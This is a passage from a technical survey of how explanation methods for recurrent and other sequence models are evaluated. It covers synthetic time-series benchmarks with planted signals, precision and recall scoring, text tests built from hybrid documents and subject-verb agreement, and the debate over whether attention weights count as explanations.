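A single box in Gaussian noise is a narrow test. In *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions*, Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2020) extended it to 70 datasets by combining ten layouts of the signal with seven kinds of background noise. Each series has 50 channels and 50 time steps. In most layouts the classes again differ by a constant, usually 1, which the experimenters add for one class and subtract for the other.

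Four of the layouts use a box that covers either more than 35% of the inputs or less than 10%, and either stays in the middle or moves from sample to sample. Four others imitate anomalies that affect less than 5% of the inputs. The anomaly is either a short burst across most channels or a long disturbance in a few, and its position can be fixed or moving. In the other two, the class depends on the signal's position rather than its value. The backgrounds include plain Gaussian noise, noisy sine waves and autoregressive series, in which each value depends on the one before.

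Ismail and colleagues applied ten attribution methods to four architectures: an LSTM, an LSTM with input-cell attention, a transformer and a temporal convolutional network (TCN), which slides learned filters along the sequence. They reported results only for models with more than 95% accuracy, which excludes models like the LSTM that had not learned to use the early box.

To evaluate a heatmap, they masked the inputs that together held 10% of the total relevance, then 20%, and so on, replacing them with fresh background noise. They recorded the model's accuracy each time. They argue that this keeps the masked data within the training distribution, since they know how the background was made. That isn't quite right, because the training data never contained a box partly replaced by background noise. In an autoregressive series, a freshly drawn value may also differ sharply from its neighbours.

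Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Time Series Explanations*, raise the same problem for masking in general. Their explainer, TimeX++, trains a generator to build a realistic series around the selected inputs and gives the classifier that series instead of the masked one. This makes the classifier's input more natural, but the result also depends on what the generator adds.

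### Precision and recall on a small grid

Since the positions of the signal are known, Ismail and colleagues could also measure precision and recall. At a given level of masking, let $H$ be the set of masked inputs and $P$ the set of planted ones. They weight every input by its relevance:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\sum_{i \in H \cap P} R_i}{\sum_{i \in H} R_i}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\sum_{i \in H \cap P} R_i}{\sum_{i \in P} R_i}$$

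In this example of three channels and four steps, the planted inputs are in bold.

| Channel | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | **8** | **1** | 0 |
| B | 1 | **6** | **0** | 0 |
| C | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

The three inputs with the highest relevance, all at step 2, hold 18 of the total relevance of 20, or 90%. Of that 18, 14 is on planted inputs, so the precision is 14/18 = 0.78. The planted inputs have a total relevance of 15, so the recall is 14/15 = 0.93.

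The weighted recall is high even though the heatmap highlights only two of the four planted inputs. An ordinary count would give a recall of 0.5. The formula weights a missed input by its relevance, so the 0 in channel B does not lower the score. A method can therefore get a high weighted recall while giving most of the signal zero relevance, and reporting the unweighted recall as well would be useful.

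Ismail and colleagues average over masking levels by taking the area under each curve. They also score steps and channels separately. In the grid above, the planted channels are A and B and the planted steps are 2 and 3.

### The right steps but the wrong channels

For the LSTM, masking the inputs that any method ranked highest reduced accuracy no more clearly than masking random inputs. The architecture had the largest effect on precision and recall, while differences between attribution methods were unclear. Ismail and colleagues conclude that LSTMs are very hard to interpret with any method. The masking curves alone don't establish this, since a network that uses evidence spread across hundreds of inputs would also lose little accuracy under any ranking.

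Across architectures, the methods were better at finding the right time steps than the right channels. They tended to give high relevance to nearly every channel in an important step, including those that contained only noise. Ismail and colleagues could produce or avoid this failure by reshaping handwritten digits. Heatmaps for a TCN were readable when each digit was one channel of 784 steps, but hard to read when it was split into two channels of 392 steps or 28 channels of 28 steps.

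They leave the mathematical cause open. For the plain gradient in a recurrent network, part of it may be that all channels in a step share the same route to the output. The gradient at step $t$ is

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_t} = U^\top \delta_t$$

where $U$ contains the input weights of the gates and the candidate, and $\delta_t$ is the output's sensitivity to them at that step. The weights in $U$ are the same at every step. If the signal moves between samples, the network needs sizeable weights for every channel that might carry it. Whenever $\delta_t$ is large, all those channels can light up together, whether or not they carry the signal this time.

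In most cases, the methods whose top inputs reduced accuracy fastest when masked had the lowest precision and recall for the planted positions. Either the masking test or the comparison with planted positions was misleading, and perhaps both were.

### Scoring the steps before the channels

Because the methods identified important steps better than important channels, Ismail and colleagues propose scoring the two separately. Temporal saliency rescaling works on top of any attribution method. To score a step, it masks the whole step, recomputes the heatmap and adds up how much each relevance changed. For steps that score above a threshold, it then masks one channel at a time and measures the change in the same way. The final relevance of an input is its step's score multiplied by its channel's score.

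*Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions* reports these results for a TCN. The first two figures for each dataset are the areas under the precision and recall curves (higher is better). The third is the area under the accuracy curve as masking increases (lower is better). SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input, and DeepSHAP averages scores over several baselines.

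| Method | Middle box: precision | Recall | Accuracy | Moving box: precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.328 | 0.457 | 64.90 | 0.229 | 0.394 | 95.35 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.300 | 0.451 | 64.00 | 0.247 | 0.395 | 92.90 |
| DeepSHAP | 0.344 | 0.452 | 68.30 | 0.288 | 0.435 | 94.05 |
| Gradient with rescaling | 0.381 | 0.471 | 62.20 | 0.326 | 0.456 | 84.00 |

Rescaling the gradient gives the best result in every column, but the gains are moderate and the table has no random ranking for comparison. When the box covers more than 35% of the inputs, a random ranking would already have a precision of around 0.35. For the LSTM, the paper shows improved example heatmaps but no comparable numbers. Rescaling did not help SmoothGrad or Gradient SHAP, which both add random noise to the input. Ismail and colleagues suggest that noisy gradients are a poor starting point for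 rescaling.

Scoring every channel in every step of a 50 × 50 series requires 2,550 extra heatmaps. Scoring channels only in the top tenth of steps reduces this to 300, but integrated gradients with 50 gradients per heatmap would still require 15,000 gradients for one sequence.

A faster version masks each step once and each channel once, which takes 100 heatmaps. It then multiplies the two sets of scores, so it can't represent a signal that moves between channels. If channel A matters only early and channel B only late, both channels and both periods get high scores, so the product also highlights A late and B early.

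The NeurIPS referees were divided about both the data and the method in *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions* (2020). One objected that six of the seven datasets in the submitted version were images with one axis relabelled as time. The published version has autoregressive and Gaussian-process backgrounds, which are much closer to what this referee asked for, although the signal is usually still a rectangular shift. The same referee doubted that gradient methods should be expected to work on LSTMs, because LSTM gradients vanish. Another found no guidance on choosing the threshold, and a third called the rescaling computationally demanding and not novel.

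The NeurIPS meta-reviewer accepted that results on synthetic data might not carry over to real data, but liked using the benchmark as "a sort of a 'unit test'". In software, a unit test checks that a small piece of code returns a known correct answer. The comparison only works if the planted positions are the correct answer for the network being explained.

Later work here has also moved away from LSTMs. *WinTSR* (2024) presents a windowed version of the rescaling and lists existing work's reliance on LSTMs and GRUs as a limitation, because practitioners now use other models. It tests its method on classification and regression.

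### Labels that depend on a hidden state

In all these datasets the network gives one answer at the end, but a hospital may want a new estimate of a patient's risk every hour. Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues (2020) designed the method FIT for such networks in *What Went Wrong and When?*. FIT scores a set of channels $S$ by how much of the latest change in the prediction their new values account for:

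$$R_{S,t} = \mathrm{KL}\big(p(y \mid X_{1:t}) \,\|\, p(y \mid X_{1:t-1})\big) - \mathrm{KL}\big(p(y \mid X_{1:t}) \,\|\, p(y \mid X_{1:t-1}, x_{S,t})\big)$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. A generative model fills in the values the formula leaves out. Suppose the predicted risk was 0.5 before the step and is 0.9 after it, and that the new heart rate alone would have raised it to 0.8. The first divergence is 0.368 and the second is 0.037, so the heart rate's score is the difference, 0.331, which is most of the change.

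FIT gives an input credit only for the change at the moment it arrives. In a subtraction task with one output at the end, the first number's effect depends on what comes later, so FIT is not suited to the networks that Arras and colleagues trained.

Crabbé and van der Schaar (2021) introduced Dynamask in *Explaining Time Series Predictions with Dynamic Masks*. For each sequence, Dynamask learns a mask that serves as the heatmap, with a value between 0 and 1 for every input. A value of 1 leaves the input unchanged, and lower values blend it with a neutral one, such as the average of its neighbours in time. An optimiser adjusts the mask to preserve the network's output while keeping the mask small and discouraging abrupt changes from step to step.

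Both papers tested their methods on a GRU using a dataset called State, which has three channels and a hidden process that switches between two states. The label depends on the second channel in one state and the third in the other, and never directly on the first. Tonekaboni and colleagues also created Switch-Feature, which has three states, with the label depending on a different channel in each. A correct heatmap should highlight one channel at every step and change channel when the state changes.

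This ground truth is incomplete because the network is not given the state and has to infer it from recent values. All three channels may help, since their distributions change with the state. Suppose the second channel reads 2 and the third reads −2. The correct label depends on the state, so the evidence for the state matters as much as either reading. A faithful heatmap would therefore give some relevance to earlier steps and to the channel that the ground truth treats as irrelevant, and the benchmark would count this as an error. Giving the network the state as an extra input would solve this problem, but the experimenter would then have to decide how much relevance the state should get.

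### Spikes, slopes and calm stretches

*Encoding Time-Series Explanations through Self-Supervised Model Behavior Consistency* (Queen et al., 2023) introduced datasets with more varied signals. Queen and colleagues mainly explained transformers and ran smaller comparisons on an LSTM and a convolutional network.

In FreqShapes, the background contains regularly spaced spikes, and the class depends on whether they point up or down and whether they are 10 or 17 steps apart. The classes in SeqComb are two rising stretches, two falling stretches, one of each, or none, so the network can't determine the class from one stretch alone. LowVar has a calm stretch in otherwise noisy data, and the class depends on that stretch's channel and average level.

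These designs make it harder for a network to solve the task with a small part of the signal, but they don't fully determine which steps it uses. In a rising stretch of 15 steps, a network may compare only the beginning with the end, while the ground truth marks all 15.

Planted signals that form a box or a continuous stretch also give methods that favour connected patches an advantage over integrated gradients, which scores each input separately. TimeX++ penalises broken-up masks because Zheng and colleagues think meaningful features usually form continuous segments, and Dynamask has a similar penalty. Smoothing the integrated-gradients heatmap along the time axis before scoring it would show how much of the difference in performance comes from this assumption alone.

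### Does the network use the whole signal?

A benchmark with planted positions counts every input in the box as correct and every input outside it as wrong, but training doesn't make the network rely on exactly those inputs. In Gaussian noise with a fixed box, the average of any three inputs inside it identifies the class 95.8% of the time, and the average of nine does so 99.9% of the time. A box that covers 35% of a 50 × 50 series has 875 inputs. A network could therefore pass the 95% accuracy threshold using only three of them, and a faithful heatmap would leave the other 872 blank.

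A network can also use inputs outside the box as well as those inside it. Suppose it adds up all 2,500 inputs and checks the sign. The box contributes 875 or −875 to the total, while the noise in the total has a standard deviation of only 50, so the network is almost never wrong. It works equally well if the box moves. But since every input has the same influence on the sum, the correct gradient heatmap is uniform, and its precision is 0.35, the same as for a random ranking.

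Gradient×Input would do only slightly better on this network. It assigns each input a relevance equal to that input's value, and the average absolute value is 1.17 inside the box and 0.80 outside. Its precision over the whole heatmap would be 0.44, even though the method is exact for linear functions.

Ismail and colleagues acknowledge that a model may not need every informative input, so they also mask inputs and measure accuracy. With so much redundancy, however, masking can't establish whether an interpretability method is correct either. If three inputs are enough for the model, masking hundreds of correctly identified ones may not change its accuracy.

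Ma and colleagues describe a similar case in electrocardiograms. A heart attack can raise one segment of the signal in some leads and lower it in opposite leads, and either pattern may be enough for a classifier to detect the attack. If the classifier relies mainly on the raised segment, an explanation that highlights both patterns would match a cardiologist's knowledge more closely than it matches how the classifier decides.

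Experimenters can answer this objection well, but it takes more work. They can add 1 to a few inputs outside the box and check whether the output changes. If it does, the network uses those inputs, and the ground truth needs to include them. They can also remove the redundancy by choosing a task in which each planted input contains information that is available nowhere else.

Forecasting tasks are well suited to planted signals. An experimenter could fill all channels with independent noise and set the target to 0.8 times channel 3's value 24 steps ago, minus 0.5 times channel 7's value 3 steps ago. A network with small errors must use both values, because nothing else in the input could replace them. The formula also determines the size and sign of each value's relevance, as in the sums and differences of Arras and colleagues, but with many channels and longer gaps. If the noise were autocorrelated,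 neighbouring steps would contain much of the same information, and the network could partly rely on them instead.

### Signals that no single step carries

A heatmap over time steps can't highlight some patterns because they have no particular position. Suppose one class consists of sine waves that repeat every 10 steps and the other of sine waves that repeat every 5, and both start at random points in the cycle. Any single value then has the same distribution in both classes. Identifying the class requires relating several values to each other, and many different sets would work equally well.

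FreqShapes has a milder version of this problem. Its ground truth marks the spikes, but the distance between them also determines the class. A network could check for another spike 10 steps after the first and, if there is none, classify the interval as 17. The decisive evidence would then be a flat stretch, and a method that correctly highlighted it would lose precision.

When the planted signal is a trend, the correct relevances may be very uneven. The best linear method for estimating a slope from evenly spaced noisy values weights each step by its distance from the middle, so the first and last steps get the largest weights and the middle one gets none. If a network had learned this method, its gradient heatmap would be faithful even though it had a gap in the centre of the planted trend.

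If the relevant features are frequencies, an explanation can score frequencies instead of time steps. The Fourier transform rewrites a series as a sum of waves. Because it is linear and reversible, one can treat the strength of each wave as an input and put the conversion back to time steps in front of the network. The network's outputs don't change, but in the sine-wave task the heatmap can now show the signal at its frequency. However, the experimenter has to know which representation to choose, and on real data that is often what the explanation was supposed to reveal.

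Ma and colleagues argue that each observed value mixes several hidden factors, so changing one value disturbs all of them. Their method, TimePNS, tries to learn these factors from the data. It then changes a single learned factor, carries the effect forward to later steps, converts the result back into a series and records how much the classifier's confidence falls. This is better suited to a frequency or a trend, but the quality of the explanation depends on the learned factors, and checking those requires a separate ground truth.

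A forecasting model can also keep such patterns out of the heatmap. *Information Bottleneck Learning for Faithful Time Series Forecasting Explanations* (Zheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) presents IB-Forecast, a non-recurrent model that first removes each channel's average level, its scale and a learned repeating profile, such as the usual daily cycle. A mask then selects a small part of what is left, and only this part can influence the rest of the forecast. The user sees the level, scale and profile separately. In one test on the electricity-transformer data, removing the profile raised the error by about 10%, from 0.388 to 0.428, so a heatmap of individual deviations would have omitted a substantial part of the explanation.

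The same paper shows that a correct explanation can get a mediocre score. Zheng and colleagues subtract sufficiency from comprehensiveness, so a score near 1 means that a few selected inputs account for almost the whole forecast. For the linear model DLinear, they computed the relevances exactly from its weights, but these scored only 0.39 on the hourly transformer data and 0.84 on weather. IB-Forecast's masks scored 0.95 and 0.85 for its own forecasts. They attribute DLinear's variation to influence spread over the whole window. Tests that reward short lists of inputs, including most tests with small planted signals, favour networks and methods that concentrate relevance in a few places. An LSTM that gradually accumulates evidence over hundreds of steps may do badly on them even if its heatmap is correct.

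## Text tests with known positions and altered attention weights

An experimenter can plant a signal in a noisy series by adding 1 to a block of values, but can't do the same to a sentence. In text, the known positions have to come from how the text is assembled or from grammar. Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018) designed one test of each kind in *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphosyntactic agreement*.

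Neither test needs people to mark the important words. Marking is expensive, and people mark the words they would use themselves to classify the text. In a collection of newsgroup posts, for example, 11 of the 13 appearances of the surname "Kolstad" are in the electronics group, so a network has probably learned to associate the name with electronics. LRP highlighted the name in one post where the human annotator had not marked it.

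### Ten sentences from different documents

Poerner and colleagues trained networks on two collections, 20 Newsgroups posts from twenty topics and Yelp reviews that are either positive or negative. They split the test documents into sentences, shuffled the sentences and joined ten at a time into a hybrid document. The network classifies the hybrid, and an interpretability method scores a hit if the word it ranks as most relevant comes from a document of the predicted class. For example, if the network assigns a hybrid to Middle East politics, the top word should come from a post in that newsgroup.

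The test assumes that the strongest evidence for a class is in the sentences from documents of that class, which isn't always true of reviews. A positive review may contain the sentence "We waited an hour for a table". If the network classifies the hybrid as negative, a method that correctly highlights "waited" gets no point.

Poerner and colleagues acknowledge such exceptions and argue that they make the absolute scores unreliable, but not the comparison between methods. The comparison is reliable only if the exceptions affect all methods equally. A more faithful method might well find the complaint in the positive review more often, and score lower as a result.

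For 14% to 20% of the newsgroup hybrids, the predicted topic matched none of the ten sentences. Poerner and colleagues discarded these hybrids, so the scores leave out the networks' most obvious mistakes.

### Which noun is the subject?

In the second test, a network reads the words before a verb and predicts whether the verb is singular or plural. The sentences come from Wikipedia, and Linzen and colleagues labelled them automatically. After "the children in the green house who broke the big telescope" the verb is plural, but after "the children in the green house said that the big telescope" it is singular. The network therefore has to identify the verb's subject, and a method scores a hit if it gives that noun the highest relevance.

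One test sentence begins "the link provided by the editor above" and has the verb "encourages". A GRU correctly predicted a singular verb. One version of LIMSSE, the method that Poerner and colleagues introduced in the same paper, gave the highest relevance to "editor". This counts as a miss on the main score but as a hit on a weaker score that accepts any noun with the predicted number.

The main score assumes that a network with the right answer got it from the subject. In this sentence "editor" is also singular, so a network that copies the number of the most recent noun would be right. A faithful heatmap for that network would highlight "editor". Changing the number of one noun at a time would show which noun the network uses. If "the links provided by the editor above" makes the prediction plural and "the link provided by the editors above" leaves it singular, the network relies on the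 subject.

It would also help to score only sentences in which the other nouns differ in number from the subject. A network that correctly predicts a plural verb after "the links provided by the editor above" can't have copied the number of "editor".

If the nearby noun leads the network to wrongly predict a singular verb here, we shouldn't expect the heatmap to highlight the subject, so Poerner and colleagues use only the weaker score for wrong predictions. But a network can infer a verb's number from words that aren't nouns. The weaker score gives no point for "few" in "few if any events in history", even though that word is a good sign of a plural verb.

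### Two tests, two different winners

Poerner and colleagues tested bidirectional networks on the hybrids and one-directional networks with 50 units on the verbs. In both tests they used LSTMs, GRUs and two quasi-recurrent networks, which combine convolutions with recurrent gates.

They also included three methods that need an introduction. DeepLIFT works much like LRP, but it distributes the difference between the output and the output for a baseline. LIMSSE runs the network on 3,000 random snippets of one to six words and fits a linear model to the outputs, whose weights are the relevances. Cell decomposition measures how much of the cell state at step $t$ survives to the end:

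$$n_t = w \cdot \Big(o_T \odot \tanh\Big(\Big(\prod_{j=t+1}^{T} f_j\Big) \odot c_t\Big)\Big), \qquad R_t = n_t - n_{t-1}$$

For the two-step unit with inputs 1 and −1, this gives relevances of 0.265 and −0.031, which add up to the output of 0.234. The method treats the gates as fixed, so it misses any information that travels through them.

The table shows the percentage of hits for the LSTMs. The last column covers wrong predictions and uses the weaker score.

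| Method | Yelp hybrids | Newsgroup hybrids | Subject of the verb | Wrong verb number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the gradient | 67 | 25 | 63 | 19 |
| Gradient×Input | 81 | 59 | 73 | 46 |
| Integrated gradients | 85 | 60 | 78 | 46 |
| Occlusion, one word | 74 | 60 | 86 | 46 |
| Occlusion, seven words | 93 | 74 | 63 | 39 |
| Cell decomposition | 92 | 77 | 86 | 57 |
| LRP, signal takes all | 91 | 79 | 86 | 52 |
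| DeepLIFT | 94 | 78 | 85 | 52 |
| LIMSSE | 93 | 83 | 67 | 55 |
| Random word | 70 | 22 | 27 | 12 |
| Word before the verb | – | – | 66 | 25 |

The Yelp scores look better than they are because even a random word is a hit 70% of the time. With only two classes, most of a hybrid usually comes from the predicted one. LRP scores 91% on Yelp and 79% on the newsgroups, but its gain over random is about the same on both, at 70% and 73% of the largest gain possible. On Yelp, gradient size does worse than picking words at random, presumably because it ignores the gradient's sign.

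The verb test has an even stronger simple baseline. Choosing the word directly before the verb finds the subject 66% of the time, so LIMSSE's 67% is only a slight improvement. LIMSSE's snippets have at most six words, so none contains both a subject and a distant verb. The method is much better suited to the hybrids, where the cues are short.

Occlusion shows the same conflict. Blanking seven words at a time works well on Yelp, because several words often express the same sentiment and removing only one leaves the others. When the test is to find a verb's subject, a seven-word window usually can't separate the subject from the words around it. A window size chosen using only one of these tests would therefore be wrong for the other.

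LRP and DeepLIFT were the most consistent methods. Across the four recurrent networks, LRP scored 84% to 92% on Yelp, 79% to 85% on the newsgroups and 86% to 91% on subjects. It used the gate rule that also succeeded on subtraction. As Arras and colleagues point out, the comparison did not include contextual decomposition or LRP's proportional rule, both of which failed on subtraction.

Gradient×Input depended much more on the network. On the newsgroup hybrids it scored 79% for the GRU but 59% for the LSTM. Poerner and colleagues first suspected saturation, since an LSTM's cell state can grow large enough to reach the flat part of tanh, while a GRU's state stays between −1 and 1. But integrated gradients, which should help with saturation, raised the LSTM's score by only one point. They suggest that 50 integration steps may have been too few. They could have checked this by using more steps.

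Each test uses only the top-ranked word. A heatmap can therefore get a perfect score even if the relevance of every other word is wrong, and the scores don't measure whether the relevances are the right size.

### Finding zeros among handwritten digits

In *Explaining Therapy Predictions with Layer-wise Relevance Propagation in Neural Networks*, Yang, Tresp and colleagues used a test with several correct positions per sequence. Their LSTM reads between 1 and 32 handwritten MNIST digits, one whole image per step, and determines whether any of them is a zero. They trained it on 10,000 sequences and tested it on 1,000. For each image, they summed the LRP relevances of all its pixels.

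The LSTM was right 97.2% of the time, averaged over five runs. If every digit is equally likely, about 73% of the sequences contain a zero, so the network learned to do more than always answer "yes". The area under the ROC curve was 0.987, so a zero had higher relevance than another digit in nearly 99% of comparisons. The area under the precision-recall curve was 0.935.

One zero is enough to make the answer "yes", but sequences that contain zeros have 2.3 on average. A network could set a flag at the first zero and ignore the rest, and a faithful heatmap would then leave the later zeros blank. The high scores suggest that this seldom happened here, or that LRP gave relevance to zeros the network didn't need. Deleting the later zeros wouldn't distinguish these explanations, because the answer is still "yes" if one zero remains. Deleting the first might, because a network that had ignored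 the later zeros would then have to use the second.

In one sequence, LRP assigned high relevance to a 6 that looks very much like a 0. The score counts this as an error, but the network probably classified the digit as a 0, in which case the heatmap is right. This could be tested by replacing the 6 with a clearer one and checking whether the output falls.

Like the adding problem, the test requires a network to remember inputs but not their order. Yang and colleagues used it to check their implementation before explaining therapy predictions for breast cancer patients. Because they tried only LRP, it is unclear whether 0.987 is a good score or one that any reasonable method would reach. For the patients, they could only compare the relevances with clinical guidelines, which tests plausibility.

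### What attention weights measure

Some recurrent classifiers come with what looks like a ready-made heatmap. Instead of passing only the last hidden state to the output layer, they compute a weighted average of all the hidden states. This mechanism is attention, and in its common additive form the weights $\alpha_t$ and the output are

$$s_t = v^\top \tanh(W_1 h_t + W_2 Q), \qquad \alpha_t = \frac{e^{s_t}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}, \qquad \hat{y} = \sigma\Big(\theta \cdot \sum_t \alpha_t h_t\Big)$$

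where $Q$ represents a question if the task has one, and $v$, $W_1$, $W_2$ and $\theta$ are learned. The weights are positive and add up to 1, so it is tempting to read them as the importance of each word. But each weight belongs to a hidden state, and an LSTM's hidden state can contain information about the whole text.

Suppose a network classifies the review "a dull film" with attention weights of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. The table shows the score $\theta \cdot h_t$ of each state. It also shows the resulting probability that the review is positive, both with these weights and after moving the 0.8 to "a".

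| What the states contain | a | dull | film | Weights 0.1, 0.8, 0.1 | Weights 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only their own word | 0.0 | −2.6 | 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.44 |
| The verdict on the whole review | −2.0 | −2.1 | −1.9 | 0.11 | 0.12 |

In the second network, the attention weights hardly matter because the LSTM has already passed information about the verdict to every state, even though the word "dull" may be the only reason for that verdict. Changing the weights therefore tests the importance of a *state*, which can be quite different from the importance of a word.

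### Shuffled weights and nearly the same output

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) argued that faithful attention weights should agree with other measures of importance, and that different weights should produce different outputs. They tested a bidirectional LSTM on film reviews (SST and IMDb), tweets about drug reactions, news articles, newsgroup posts, hospital discharge summaries, questions about a text, and pairs of sentences in which one may imply the other.

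They first ranked words by attention, by gradient, and by the effect of leaving each word out, then compared the attention ranking with the other two. Their measure, Kendall's τ, is the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A τ of 0.4 therefore means agreement on 70% of pairs. For contrast, they tested a simple network that processes each word separately before taking the attention-weighted average.

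| Dataset | LSTM: attention and gradient | LSTM: attention and leave-one-out | Separate words: attention and gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.69 |
| IMDb | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.66 |
| Hockey or baseball posts | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.66 |
| Diabetes summaries | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.68 |
| Anaemia summaries | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.81 |
| Questions on CNN articles | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |

The figures for the first five datasets are for the positive class. On average, the gradient and leave-one-out rankings agreed with each other better than either agreed with attention, by more than 0.2.

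The high correlations in the last column are partly a matter of algebra. Jain and Wallace held the attention weights fixed when they took the gradient. With $z$ for the score before σ, the gradient for the network with separate words is then

$$\frac{\partial z}{\partial x_t} = \alpha_t\, \theta \cdot \frac{\partial h_t}{\partial x_t}$$

so each word's gradient contains its own attention weight as a factor. In the LSTM, the input $x_t$ affects many hidden states, and the gradient adds up their terms, each with a different weight. This supports Jain and Wallace's suspicion that the trouble comes from mixing words in the hidden states, but it also means that 0.69 is not an independent confirmation of attention in the simpler network.

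A low correlation doesn't show which measure is wrong. Jain and Wallace say that gradients and leave-one-out scores are not ground truth, and that the order of many unimportant words may add noise. But they argue that such noise should also have lowered the correlation between gradients and leave-one-out scores.

Next, they kept the hidden states fixed and shuffled each text's attention weights 100 times. In many cases the median change in the output was small, even when one word had originally received most of the attention. For one negative film review, the median change was 0.006.

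Finally, they searched for weights as different as possible from the original ones that changed the output by no more than 0.01, or 0.05 for question answering. They measured the difference between the weights with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which ranges from 0 for identical weights to 0.69 for weights on entirely different words. For many texts, the search found weights with a divergence close to the maximum. In the film review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the new ones highlighted "was", but the predicted probability of a positive review was 0.01 with both.

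Positive diabetes cases were an exception. Shuffling the weights changed the output considerably, and it was hard to find very different weights that gave the same output. Jain and Wallace suggest that a few words identify the disease with near certainty. In terms of the "dull film" example, the LSTM apparently hadn't spread the information from those words to every state.

### When the network doesn't need attention

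Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlations convincing but objected to the altered weights. Attention is part of the trained network, which computes the weights from the hidden states. Jain and Wallace instead chose new weights separately for each text, without showing that any trained network would produce them. An average IMDb review has 179 words, and the weights only have to combine 179 states into one number, so it isn't surprising that many different sets of weights give nearly the same prediction.

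They first checked whether attention was useful by training networks with equal weights on every state. They also tested the learned weights in a simpler classifier, a multilayer perceptron (MLP) that sees each word without its neighbours and averages the results using weights supplied from outside. The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision and recall. The adversary in the last column is a network they trained to have different attention weights.

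| Dataset | LSTM, learned weights | LSTM, equal weights | MLP, equal weights | MLP, own learned weights | MLP, LSTM's weights | MLP, adversary's weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.404 | 0.699 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
| Anaemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.873 | 0.920 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
| SST | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.812 | 0.817 | 0.824 | 0.592 |
| IMDb | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.863 | 0.888 | 0.905 | 0.700 |

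Equal attention weights lowered the LSTM's score only from 0.942 to 0.934 on the hockey and baseball posts, and from 0.964 to 0.960 on news articles. Wiegreffe and Pinter dropped both datasets because "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". This weakens one of Jain and Wallace's most striking results, the correlation of 0.13, which comes from the hockey and baseball posts.

They also trained eight LSTMs from different random starting points to see how much attention varies without deliberate changes. The weights were surprisingly stable on SST. For negative diabetes cases they differed a good deal between runs, so finding different weights there is less impressive.

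The MLP performed better with the LSTM's attention weights than with weights it learned itself on all four datasets, which shows that the LSTM's weights are useful. But weights can be useful without being faithful to the LSTM. For example, a manually compiled list of sentiment words would probably also help an MLP classify film reviews, although it would have no connection with the LSTM.

The MLP does surprisingly well for a network that ignores word order. On IMDb with the LSTM's weights, it scores 0.905, about the same as the LSTM. These datasets are therefore a rather weak test of how attention works in a network that has to use word order.

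### A network trained to disagree

To meet their own objection, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained complete networks to imitate the original's outputs with different attention weights. For each text, the loss was

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{TVD}(\hat{y}_a, \hat{y}_b) - \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b)$$

where $b$ is the original network and $a$ is the adversary. TVD, the total variation distance, is simply the change in probability when there are two classes. A larger λ rewards the adversary more for different attention.

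On IMDb with λ at 0.0008, the adversary's outputs differed from the original's by 0.014 on average, its attention weights diverged by 0.405, and its F1 score was 0.906. Raising λ to 0.001 increased the divergence to 0.615, close to the maximum of 0.69, and the F1 score was still 0.905. On the diabetes summaries, the same setting produced a divergence of 0.646 but lowered the F1 score to 0.690.

Wiegreffe and Pinter concede that such results support the claim that attention is easy to manipulate, though less easy than Jain and Wallace's separate searches suggested. They put more emphasis on how poorly the adversary's weights guided the MLP. On IMDb, the MLP scored 0.700 with those weights, compared with 0.863 with equal weights. Anaemia was an exception, perhaps because the adversary's weights there were closer to the original ones.

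Jain and Wallace changed the attention weights in a single network and found that its output often stayed the same, which is direct evidence about that network. Wiegreffe and Pinter's adversary is a second network. If it reaches the same outputs by a different computation, as the counter and the automaton do, each network's attention could be faithful to its own computation. The adversary therefore shows that networks with the same outputs can have different attention weights, but not that the original network's attention is unfaithful.

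### What remains in dispute

Both papers accept that very different attention weights can produce nearly the same output in some LSTM classifiers. They disagree about whether this disqualifies attention as an explanation. Wiegreffe and Pinter argue that attention can be *an* explanation without being the only one, and that only a study with people can judge whether an explanation is plausible. They agree that researchers looking for a single faithful interpretation should be cautious.

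Jain and Wallace acknowledge that a text may have several valid explanations, and that the attention mechanism might be very unlikely to produce the weights they found. But they think a faithful heatmap should highlight all the valid explanations. The two *a*'s in "aacb" raised the same question of what a faithful heatmap should highlight, and no experiment on attention weights can answer it.

*The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) argues that anyone who wants faithful scores for the inputs should use attribution methods, which exist for that purpose, instead of attention. This is persuasive for LSTMs, because an attribution method can trace the output through the hidden states back to the words, while attention weights score only the hidden states.

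Akula and Zhu (2022), in *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, also dispute that attention is a plausible explanation. They studied whether it increased people's trust in and reliance on the model, using only tasks where attention correlates well with other measures of importance. They concluded that even on these tasks, attention doesn't work as an explanation. Because they studied the effect on people, their results can't settle whether the weights are faithful. The debate is unlikely to end soon, according to the survey *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023).

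A more promising use of attention combines the weights with their gradients, as in the 2026 comparison of clinical models that included the recurrent StageNet. The gradient measures how much the output responds to each weight. In the "dull film" example, it would show that moving attention between the LSTM's states has almost no effect on the output. It still wouldn't identify "dull" as the word responsible, because information from that word entered the states before attention was applied.

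## Deleting the inputs ranked most relevant

Most real sequences have no known relevant positions to check a heatmap against. For example, there is no rule for which hour of a patient's hospital record should have determined the prediction. A deletion test needs only a trained network and some data, so an experimenter can still run one on almost any task.

### Five inputs, removed one at a time

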